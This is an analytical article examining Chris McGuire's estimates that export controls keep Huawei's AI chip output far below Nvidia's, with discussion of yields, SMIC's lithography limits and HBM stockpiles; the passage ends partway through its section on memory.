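# Chris McGuire's analysis of the limits on Huawei and SMIC chip production

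## McGuire's claim and the background it needs

Chris McGuire is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, who studies technology competition between the United States and China. Since autumn 2025 he has argued that Huawei, China's leading designer of chips for artificial intelligence, is falling further behind its American rival Nvidia. He attributes this mainly to export controls, the rules the United States and its allies use to restrict what firms may sell to China. He concludes that loosening those controls would give China computing power it cannot make for itself.

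McGuire went through the arithmetic in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a long interview from autumn 2025, a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. He gave a fuller version, with its assumptions listed, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an article for CFR in December 2025. A week before the article, the Trump administration had announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor and that the controls were therefore losing their effect. McGuire replied that Huawei would produce only about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on assumptions he considered very generous to Huawei.

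McGuire helped write the policy he now assesses. He spent about a decade as a civil servant, and from 2022 to 2024 he worked at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. His CFR staff biography, *Chris McGuire*, says that he "crafted and implemented" the Biden administration's technology protection strategy, including all its semiconductor export controls. He returned to the State Department for the first months of the second Trump administration, then joined CFR.

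McGuire therefore has a stake in how the controls are judged. He does criticize them, but mostly for being too weak. He told ChinaTalk that the 2022 version contained "big fundamental errors" that took a long time to correct. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his November 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) judged the controls on chipmaking equipment to be "working—but not well enough". More importantly, his estimates rest on company roadmaps and published production forecasts, which anyone can check.

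### How an AI chip comes together

An AI chip is a packaged processor for training or running AI models. It contains one or more logic dies, which do the calculating, connected to memory. A die is a piece of silicon cut from a round wafer. Huawei's best-known AI chip, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies.

Several firms help make Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei designs them, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fabricates the dies, building up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer. The memory comes either from abroad, chiefly from South Korean firms whose products Huawei stockpiled, or from CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that is trying to replace them. A packaging firm then joins the dies and memory into one working part. Nvidia's chips go through the same steps at other firms.

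| Step | Huawei's chain | Nvidia's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei | Nvidia |
| Fabrication of logic dies | SMIC, in China | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan |
| Memory | Korean stockpile; CXMT | SK Hynix and other large memory makers |
| Packaging | Chinese packaging firms | Mainly TSMC |

McGuire treats Nvidia's and Huawei's chip production as two separate systems because, he says, US regulation separated them. Nvidia can use the best supplier in the world at each step, while Huawei has to find or build a Chinese one. A shortage at any single step limits the number of chips Huawei can finish.

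The gap between the two fabricators starts with the process node, the generation of chipmaking technology. Nodes have names such as 7 nm (nanometres), and a smaller number means denser transistors. The number no longer describes the size of any particular feature, but it still ranks the generations. SMIC's best established process is in the 7 nm class, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*. Nvidia's last AI chip at that node was the A100, released in 2020.

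McGuire says SMIC is stuck there because of its equipment, above all its lithography machines, which print circuits with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older generation. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength and can print finer patterns in a single pass. China can buy some DUV machines but no EUV machines. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count several hundred DUV machines already in China and expect them to be capable of printing millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. Like McGuire, they want tighter controls, but they are much more worried about how much China can already make.

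Not every die that a fab prints works. Yield is the share of dies, or of packaged chips, that work, and the yields of the two stages multiply. Suppose a fab prints 100 dies and half of them work. The 50 good dies are enough for 25 two-die chips, and if packaging succeeds four times in five, 20 chips reach customers. Large dies tend to have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a defect. This is one reason Huawei's success with phones is a poor guide to its prospects in AI. Phone chips are much smaller, as McGuire pointed out in a 2026 CFR podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, so a fab can make them with far fewer failures.

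High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the logic die and feeds it data quickly. Without HBM, the logic die is idle much of the time. Training a model requires both fast calculation and fast memory. McGuire notes that memory bandwidth often matters more than calculation speed for inference, which means running a finished model.

US export rules measure that speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The A100 can carry out 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It can carry out twice as many 8-bit operations, 624 trillion a second, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from raising a chip's score by quoting its speed on less precise arithmetic.

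From there McGuire gets to the quantity he cares about most, aggregate computing power, which is performance per chip multiplied by the number of chips made. Other analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, which give a chip's performance as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. By this measure, many weak chips can stand in for fewer strong ones, which is Huawei's declared strategy. McGuire accepts the strategy in principle. He told ChinaTalk that government analysts assumed in 2024 that China could link chips together without losing any performance. But he argues that Huawei cannot make enough chips.

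McGuire uses the TPP that each manufacturer advertises, so his figures leave out memory bandwidth, reliability and software. He thinks including real-world performance would make Huawei look worse, which is plausible, but the multiplication alone does not establish it.

### The controls from 2020 to 2024

In 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations to which firms may not export without a licence. This did little to stop TSMC, which was making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. On 15 May 2020 the Commerce Department closed that route by extending the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies "Direct Product Rule" to Restrict Transfers*, knowingly supplying Huawei with such goods became a violation.

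The test was broad, covering chips Huawei designed if the equipment essential to making them at a foreign factory included listed American equipment or foreign equipment derived from listed American technology. Even testing equipment counted as essential, according to *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Chips already in production could ship until September 2020. Huawei lost TSMC as a manufacturer because every advanced fab needed American tools.

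This episode is McGuire's best evidence that Huawei's problem is manufacturing. The Ascend 910A, which Huawei designed in 2019 and TSMC made, had better specifications than Nvidia's leading chip of the time, the V100. Production of the 910A stopped in 2020. The comparison somewhat overstates Huawei's strength, because the V100 dated from 2017 and Nvidia was about to replace it. Even so, Huawei could design a chip that matched Nvidia's in 2019, so it did not lack capable designers.

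Nor was the cut-off watertight. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, McGuire writes, and nobody outside knows how many of the Ascend chips sold since then contain them. The government was still working on the problem in late 2026. A rule of November that year reimposed restrictions meant to keep Chinese shell companies from making AI chips at TSMC and Samsung, which had been on the books without full enforcement, according to McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

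The October 2022 controls extended the restrictions from Huawei to all of China. They barred the sale to China of AI chips at least as capable as the A100, and they used the 2020 method to cover chips made in foreign factories. Other Chinese designers therefore also lost access to TSMC for advanced AI chips. The same package restricted the tools Chinese fabs would need to make such chips. McGuire regards the tools as the foundation of the controls. Five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands, the source of the most advanced lithography machines. The United States therefore needed Japanese and Dutch cooperation, and McGuire complains that neither country has fully matched the American rules.

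China could still buy HBM for two more years, until the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted it in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The control covers every kind of HBM stack then in production, including stacks from outside the United States, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explained. Its purpose was to reach those foreign stacks, because Korean firms dominate the market. The ban applies to HBM as a separate product, so an Nvidia chip that the US government has approved for China can still carry the same memory inside its package.

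### Why computing power, and why the largest possible lead

McGuire's analysis rests on the premise that the main American advantage over China in AI is hardware. On CFR's podcast *Are We Ready?* in November 2025, he said that China has about four times as many engineers and that neither side has a great advantage in algorithms. He said China has at least as much data, because it can use both the open internet and what is behind its own firewall, and its companies are quicker to put applications into use. In hardware, he sees a large American advantage in both the quality and the quantity of chips. In his December article, he adds electricity to China's strengths and states the point more strongly, writing that China "either equals or surpasses the United States" in everything except computing power.

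That is probably too strong. In the same podcast, McGuire said that the United States still led in high-quality research and attracted the very best people, although he was speaking of technology in general. The claim about chips is better supported, in part by statements from Chinese researchers. At a meeting at Tsinghua University in January 2026, the Alibaba scientist Lin Junyang put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at 20 percent at most, because of the gap in computing power. Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, named production capacity as the main bottleneck. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strict controls, quoted both in testimony to Congress (FDD 2026). Their employers would gain from easier access to chips, but they were talking to other Chinese researchers and seem to have had little to gain by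 exaggerating.

An advantage in chips is only worth protecting if chips determine how good AI models are. McGuire's evidence for this is that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018, doubling about every six months. He says that when the 2022 controls were drafted, he thought it was only a strong possibility that this trend would continue. Officials went ahead because they expected the policy to be worthwhile either way.

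McGuire wants the largest possible lead, not just some lead, because he expects AI to underpin both the economy and military power. He told ChinaTalk that he was thinking mainly of three military uses: logistics and decision-making, cyber operations, and autonomous systems such as drones. He thinks that when two AI systems compete, the better one may simply win. The lead also has to be large enough to offset slow adoption. If the United States is a year ahead but its military takes a year to start using a new system, while China's does so immediately, the two countries are tied.

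This is why he prefers a fixed limit. If the most powerful chip China may buy stays at the 2020 level, the gap widens every year without any new decision. The alternative is to let Nvidia sell chips slightly better than China's best, but McGuire objects that this rewards American companies for exaggerating what Huawei can do.

Sebastian Mallaby, a CFR colleague of McGuire's, supported the controls in 2022 but has since come to doubt them. In the 2026 CFR podcast, he told McGuire that Chinese models were only three to six months behind, and that how quickly a country builds AI into real work may matter more than that gap. He also thought that by treating China as the adversary, the United States had lost a possible partner in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

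McGuire answered that China's government would not have cooperated in good faith, since it regards arms control as a device the Americans used to defeat the Soviet Union. He said that a lab with relatively few chips could still build a capable model, but that the controls would hurt more as the cost of staying near the frontier rose. He thought it "not impossible" that by 2027 or 2028 the whole of China would lack the computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, provided the United States did not sell it a great deal. He also conceded that Chinese labs can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones, and that this becomes more useful to them as the American models improve.

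## How he estimates Huawei's output against Nvidia's

McGuire compares the aggregate computing power of the chips that Huawei and Nvidia produce each year. He takes each chip's TPP from the companies' public roadmaps. Nvidia presented its roadmap in March 2025, with specifications for the chips it planned for 2026 and 2027, and Huawei presented its own that September. The production numbers are much less certain, at least for Huawei, so he runs the calculation twice, once with a figure from the top of the published range and once with double that figure.

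### The gap between single chips

In December 2025 McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, the Ascend 910C, and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. A couple of months earlier he had told ChinaTalk that the figures were about four times and twenty-six times.

The 4 and the 5 can be reconciled by looking at how each source rates the 910C. In the interview, he treated it as roughly equal to an H100 and said Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as an H100. The article puts the 910C at only 80 percent of the TPP of Nvidia's H100 generation, and four divided by 0.8 is five.

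The difference between 17 and 26 most likely comes from the number format. Both figures fit a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra with Huawei's Ascend 960, which were both due in the second half of 2027. Nvidia's roadmap included a 144-chip Rubin Ultra system that would reach 15 exaflops (15 million trillion operations a second) in 4-bit arithmetic and 5 exaflops in 8-bit. That is about 104 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) per chip at 4 bits and 35 at 8 bits. Huawei planned 4 petaflops at 4 bits and 2 at 8 bits for the 960, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. On these figures, the Nvidia chip would be about 26 times as fast at 4 bits and 17 times as fast at 8 bits.

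TPP removes this kind of ambiguity only for chips that, like the A100, run twice as fast at half the bit length. Rubin Ultra was going to run three times as fast, so its TPP depends on which bit length the analyst uses to calculate it. McGuire's published figure uses the one more favorable to Huawei.

### From chips to yearly totals

When McGuire wrote, the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2025 production was the Commerce Department's 200,000 chips. People familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies, enough for 750,000 two-die chips, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it was short of memory. Bloomberg reported that Huawei would make 600,000 chips in 2026, double its 2025 output. McGuire told ChinaTalk that this implied about 300,000 for 2025, roughly in line with the government's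 number, which he was inclined to trust.

For the article, he used 400,000 as his median case, although it was the top of the published range, and doubled it for his aggressive case. For Nvidia, he started from Huang's statement that the company would make four to five million chips in 2025 and assumed production would grow by 50% in each of the next two years. The table gives his numbers. The 2026 median share is half the aggressive share because both cases use the same mix of chips.

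| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei models | 910C | Half 910C, half 950 | 950 |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.125 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, median | Under 3% | About 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive | About 5% | 4% | 2% |

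The 4 percent figure for 2026 can be checked by hand. McGuire assumed that each new Nvidia chip would make up 20 percent of the company's production in its first year and 80 percent in its second, so his 2026 Nvidia total is mostly B300s, with some of the newer Rubin chips. A 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, gives speeds of 13.5 petaflops for the B300 and 35 for Rubin, both in 4-bit arithmetic.

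| Chip | Number made (aggressive case) | TPP per chip | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1 million | 12,700 | 12.7 billion |
| Ascend 950 | 1 million | 8,000 | 8 billion |
| Nvidia B300 | 5.4 million | 54,000 | 292 billion |
| Nvidia Rubin | 1.35 million | 140,000 | 189 billion |

Huawei's two rows come to 20.7 billion and Nvidia's to 481 billion, which makes Huawei's share 4.3 percent.

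Huawei's share falls even though McGuire estimates that it at least doubles production every year. In his 2027 estimate, Huawei makes only the 950, which has a lower TPP than the 910C because Huawei gave it smaller dies. Doubling the number of chips therefore increases Huawei's total computing power by only about half, while Nvidia's roughly triples.

In the interview, McGuire had calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia, if Nvidia made seven to eight million and each was equivalent to 26 of Huawei's. This assumed that both companies would make only their best chip, which he said was probably not accurate. The article gives a more modest estimate, that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's output.

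### Epoch AI's figures for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei also expects to ship 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch's estimates are twice McGuire's median case for 2025 and one and a half times it for 2026. The 2025 comparison slightly overstates Huawei's output, because some of those chips were 910Bs, and a 910C contains two 910B processors in one package. Even so, McGuire's median was too low on chip numbers, and the Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 was much too low.

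Yet Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million Huawei chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, only 3.8 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure reaches only 6 percent.

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, but its chips provide just under 4 percent as much total computing power because they are much slower on average. Nearly 1.1 million of them are Ascend 950s, each with about half the computing power of an H100, and the other 430,000 are 910Cs, each with about 0.8 times the power of an H100. The average Huawei chip therefore has 0.6 times the power of an H100, less than a sixth of the average Nvidia chip's 3.9.

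Nvidia also fell short of what McGuire expected. He called his assumptions about the company relatively conservative, but his figure of 6.75 million chips for 2026 is higher than Epoch AI's 5.9 million. His percentages imply that Nvidia would make about 33 million H100-equivalents that year, compared with Epoch AI's 23 million. The gap is partly due to Epoch AI's lower chip count and partly due to its rating Nvidia's chips by their 8-bit speed.

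The 4 percent estimate has proved about right, but it came from McGuire's aggressive case. His median case implied about 2 percent, and Huawei is on course for nearly double that. This counts against him less if Huawei can't repeat it, which is possible given Epoch AI's estimate that about a third of the 2026 chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

McGuire also wrote that Huawei's first planned chip with more processing performance or memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H200 was the Ascend 960, due in the last quarter of 2027 and probably not widely available until 2028. In September 2026 Huawei split the 960 into two chips and said that the 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Ma (2026) pointed out in the state-run Global Times article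 *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that the 960DT would be three quarters ahead of the original schedule.

On paper, the 960DT beats the H200. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists it at 2 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and 4 in 4-bit, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 9.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth. *Ascend 910*, a page of technical notes drawn largely from Huawei's keynotes, questions where some of these figures came from. They are probably sound, though, because they match Huawei's 2025 plan for the 960, and the totals Huawei gave for a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s also work out at about 2 and 4 petaflops per chip.

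With a speed of 2 petaflops at 8 bits, the 960DT would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 16,000, compared with about 15,800 for the H200, so it would fall behind if its speed were 2 percent lower. Its memory bandwidth would be twice the H200's 4.8 terabytes a second.

The chip had not launched by early December 2026. Violante (2026), in *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980*, still gave the first quarter of 2027 as the launch date, though she said she was relying on rumours. Huawei's record on the previous generation is better on dates than on speed. It released the Ascend 950PR on 20 March 2026, within the planned quarter, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). Huawei had promised 2 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic for the 950 series, but only the top version of the 950DT reaches that. The first card to use the 950PR delivers 1.56 petaflops,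 and the fastest version of the chip delivers 1.78, according to *Ascend 910*.

McGuire read Huawei's roadmap correctly, but Huawei later revised it. If the 960DT arrives on time, his estimate of when Huawei could pass the H200 will have been about nine months too late.

The revision also puts his factor of seventeen in doubt. Epoch AI expects a similar gap of 17.5 times in 2027, but that is the ratio of the ordinary Rubin's 35 petaflops to the Ascend 950's 2. Epoch AI also cites reports that Nvidia's large Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed until 2028. Against a 960DT with 4 petaflops, the ordinary Rubin's lead would be about nine times.

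This changes the yearly totals much less. If all four million Huawei chips in McGuire's aggressive case for 2027 were 960s instead of 950s, Huawei's computing power would double, from 2 to about 4 percent of Nvidia's. That is surely too optimistic for a chip in its first year. If Nvidia also made only ordinary Rubins that year and no Rubin Ultras, the share would be about 4.5 percent.

### What the calculation leaves out

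McGuire expects that most of the things his method ignores would make China look worse, and he is probably right about other chipmakers. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, hoped to sell 300,000 chips in a year, which McGuire calculates would add 12 percent to Huawei's 2025 total in his aggressive case. Google's own AI chips would add 34 percent to Nvidia's total. Including both would lower the Chinese share from about 5 percent to a little over 4. Both totals would still be far from complete, because McGuire gives no figures for AMD, which he names as another American chipmaker, or for the chips that Alibaba and Baidu design for themselves.

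He is probably also right about real-world performance. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, although its TPP would suggest 80 percent. Applying that discount to all of Huawei's chips would reduce the 4 percent figure to 3 percent. But this is a single result for one chip, and it is weak evidence about training because it concerns running models. The evidence on training is worse for Huawei. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's trouble to immature software, which could improve as Chinese labs are pushed to use Ascend chips and report problems.

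AI developers increasingly use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers because they are faster to process and often precise enough. McGuire notes that the 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has no native support for these formats in floating point, the kind of arithmetic that AI models mostly use, while Nvidia's recent chips do. Huawei's Ascend 950 supports both formats and is faster than the 910C in each. It reaches 1 petaflop in 8-bit floating point and 2 in 4-bit, while the 910C can do no better than its 16-bit speed of about 0.8. McGuire emphasizes that Huawei's next chip would be worse than its current one, which is true by TPP (8,000 for the 950 against 12,700 for the 910C) but not for low-precision floating-point work.

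Of the factors McGuire leaves out of his yearly totals, memory bandwidth would help Huawei most. He does compare the bandwidth of individual chips, and told ChinaTalk that Nvidia's lead there would be four to eight times, much smaller than its lead in TPP. Epoch AI's mix of chips for 2026 allows a rough estimate of the totals. Huawei's 1.5 million chips have a combined bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes a second. If all 5.9 million Nvidia chips were B300s, with 8 terabytes a second each, Huawei's share would be 8 percent. If a fifth of them were Rubins, with 22 each, it would be 6 percent. For generating text from a finished model, where bandwidth is often the limit, Huawei may therefore be one and a half to two times as strong as the 4 percent suggests, though still far behind Nvidia.

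Huawei's admirers most often cite its very large systems. The CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks so that they work almost as one machine. Its total TPP is about a quarter higher than that of Nvidia's standard rack of 72 B300s, but it uses more than five times as many chips. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the end of 2026, is meant to link 8,192 Ascend 950s.

McGuire replies that linking chips does not produce more of them. He told ChinaTalk that fitting 15,000 chips into one system gives little advantage to a company that can build only four such systems. On his aggressive assumptions, Huawei could make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by the end of 2027, while Nvidia made almost 300,000 of its racks. His totals already assume that Huawei loses nothing by linking chips together, so a better network cannot raise them.

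That assumption is generous, at least for the largest systems. Epoch AI explains that all the chips in a CloudMatrix can communicate at full speed simultaneously, but that the 8,192 chips in a SuperPoD cannot. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Some jobs suit this design. Many recent models consist of numerous "experts", only a few of which handle any given piece of text, and spreading them over thousands of chips gives each weak chip less to do. Huawei has not published the network measurements that would show how well the design works in practice.

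Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems by September 2026, up from about 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). At 384 chips each, they would hold roughly as much computing power as 300,000 H100s. Nvidia makes that much in five days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its 2026 output. McGuire did allow that China might be able to support one real competitor in the Chinese market if it put all its efforts into a single AI company, though he thought it would still be very hard to compete with the American industry. His yearly totals do not show how strong such a company would be, because they measure what a country makes rather than what its best-supplied lab can use.

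## What holds production back: yields, tools and memory

Huawei makes fewer and slower chips than Nvidia, and both problems start with the size of the dies SMIC can make in quantity.

Defects fall roughly at random on a wafer, and in the simplest model a single defect ruins a die. If a wafer has D defects per square millimetre on average, the chance that a die of area A has no defects is e^(−D×A), so yield falls exponentially as dies get bigger. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm². If 70 percent of those dies work, D is about 0.0026, and 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect rate.

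The Ascend 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 has two of about 400 mm². The table uses the same defect rate and a standard 300 mm wafer for both.

| Die | Area | Yield | Die sites per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | 459 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |

One wafer would therefore supply 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Each 950 has 63 percent of the 910C's TPP, yet Huawei would get more than twice as much total TPP by using the wafer for 950s. If every die worked, the gain would be only about an eighth.

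McGuire read the 950's lower TPP as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips in China. The chip's smaller die supports his reading, since a company with good yields would have had little reason to shrink its dies. But shrinking the die is also a sensible response to the problem, and it should raise Huawei's total output even though each chip is weaker.

Epoch AI assumed the 70 percent figure, and the real defect rate could be quite different. Manufacturers can still use some faulty dies by switching off the damaged part, which makes large dies less wasteful than the formula implies.

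### Who made the 910C's dies

McGuire also inferred from the 950 that Huawei may have made its earlier chips larger because TSMC, not SMIC, had fabricated most or all of their dies. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. But a teardown reveals only the origin of the chips that were opened, so it cannot show how many dies came from SMIC overall.

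McGuire's suggestion is at least possible given the quantities involved. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei would ship about 1.3 million Ascends over 2024 and 2025. Those chips would have needed 2 to 2.2 million dies, or up to 2.8 million if packaging failed a fifth of the time. Huawei had received more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for all of those chips.

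Patel and colleagues nevertheless thought SMIC was making Ascend dies in volume. They expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which would then have to wait for memory. McGuire himself has not been entirely consistent on this. In November 2025, a month before the article, he testified that China was probably making some 7 nm AI chips domestically.

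### How many wafers it would take to match Nvidia

McGuire also used yields to argue that Huawei could never match Nvidia by volume. He told ChinaTalk that making 200 million chips in 2027 would take 11 million wafers, most of TSMC's annual production of 17 million. He assumed that 30 percent of the dies would work, that packaging would succeed 75 percent of the time, and that half of the available wafers would go to Ascends and the rest to phone chips and other products.

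On those assumptions, 11 million wafers is too low. A wafer with 80 die sites would provide 24 working dies, 18 of which would survive packaging. Dividing 200 million by 18 gives 11.1 million wafers, so McGuire seems to have counted one die per chip, although the 910C and the 950 both have two. With two dies per chip, Huawei would need 22 million wafers. His figure also leaves out the 50 percent allocation. If Ascends received only half of the wafers, China would have to produce 44 million in total, about two and a half times TSMC's output.

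His pessimistic case has a similar problem. He said Huawei would need all of TSMC's production if its fabrication yield were 10 percent and its packaging yield 50 percent. The same method gives 50 million wafers, or roughly three times TSMC's production, even with one die per chip.

Correcting each of these mistakes strengthens McGuire's case. The target of 200 million chips is more doubtful, because it assumes that Nvidia's best chip will be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. If the ratio were nine, as it would be for an ordinary Rubin against a 960DT, Huawei would need about 68 million chips and 7.5 million wafers. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, or just under a million a year, so Huawei can't match Nvidia on any of these assumptions.

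Yields matter much more for the number of chips Huawei can make. The same SemiAnalysis report put SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. That would be enough for 3.2 million 910Cs a year on McGuire's better assumptions, or 360,000 on his worse ones, which give Ascends a quarter of the wafers.

The best estimates from 2026 are assumptions too, since SMIC does not publish its yields. Epoch AI assumes a packaging yield of 80 percent, close to McGuire's better figure. Its phone-chip example implies fabrication yields of 18 percent for the 910C and 35 percent for the 950. McGuire called his 30 percent fabrication yield generous, which it probably was for the 910C but not for the smaller dies that Huawei now uses.

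### What SMIC can do without EUV

SMIC's low yields are partly due to its equipment. A DUV machine cannot print the finest patterns of a 7 nm chip in one exposure, so SMIC splits each pattern into coarser ones and prints them one after another, a method called multipatterning. Every extra pass takes machine time, which lowers output and raises costs. Each pass also has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so more can go wrong.

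An EUV machine would avoid many of those passes. McGuire recounts that the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to block EUV exports to China in 2019 and put SMIC on the Entity List a year later. ASML has never sold an EUV system to a Chinese customer, according to a Reuters report reproduced on the industry forum SemiWiki.

SMIC has still made progress. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of an N+3 phone processor that found continued gains in density but much lower efficiency than foreign competitors. Epoch AI expects the next process, N+4, to increase density by about 20 percent, and thinks SMIC will get no further than the equivalent of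 5 nm before 2030. McGuire's phrase "stuck at 7nm" is right about the class of process but leaves out the improvement within it.

The controls have done less to limit how many 7 nm wafers SMIC can make. According to McGuire, China bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The 2024 purchases made up 70 percent of ASML's worldwide sales of these machines. Patel and colleagues point out that the NXT:1980, a model the Dutch rules allow into China, can make 7 nm chips. Even some SMIC plants may buy it.

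The American rules are stricter than the Dutch and Japanese ones. They bar all US tools from SMIC South, which has China's largest 7 nm production line, and they stop Americans from servicing equipment there. Dutch and Japanese companies may still sell the plant less advanced tools and send engineers to maintain its existing equipment. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. If so, SMIC's present output depends on a service that the Netherlands has chosen not to restrict.

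China is trying to end that dependence. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) reports that SMIC is testing an immersion DUV machine from the Chinese startup Yuliangsheng, but cautions that such tools take years to become commercially viable. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that Chinese chipmakers are replacing foreign tools even where this lowers quality and efficiency in the short term. In his testimony, however, McGuire estimated that a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips at 90 nm, a process that dates from 2004.

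McGuire told ChinaTalk that China could conceivably learn to make everything on earth except an EUV machine. His testimony cited an estimate by ASML's chief executive that China was 10 to 15 years from matching ASML's best technology. Weeks later, in December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

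ASML had its own EUV prototype in 2001 and needed nearly two more decades to reach commercial chipmaking. China may move faster because it knows that the approach works. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV tools, and EUV tools not yet ready for commercial use. On that timetable, Chinese EUV would not affect McGuire's forecasts for 2026 and 2027, but in the early 2030s it could start to raise the limit he describes.

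Huawei also hopes to get around the ceiling by stacking logic dies. Epoch AI notes that US controls do not explicitly cover many of the tools for this, including the machines that bond the dies. Yield is again the obstacle, because at the defect rate used above, two 400 mm² dies picked at random would both work only 12 percent of the time. Huawei would have to test dies before bonding them or greatly reduce defects. It plans to gain experience with phone chips first and does not expect to stack an Ascend until 2030.

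### Memory

McGuire followed SemiAnalysis in telling ChinaTalk that HBM was Huawei's "number one constraint", ahead of logic dies. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, because Ascend production would need at most 20,000 of its wafers a month. They also noted that in trade talks China had asked the United States to relax controls on HBM, but not on lithography tools or access to TSMC.

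Until then, Huawei had relied on stockpiled HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. Samsung supplied 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile would have been enough for about 1.6 million chips.

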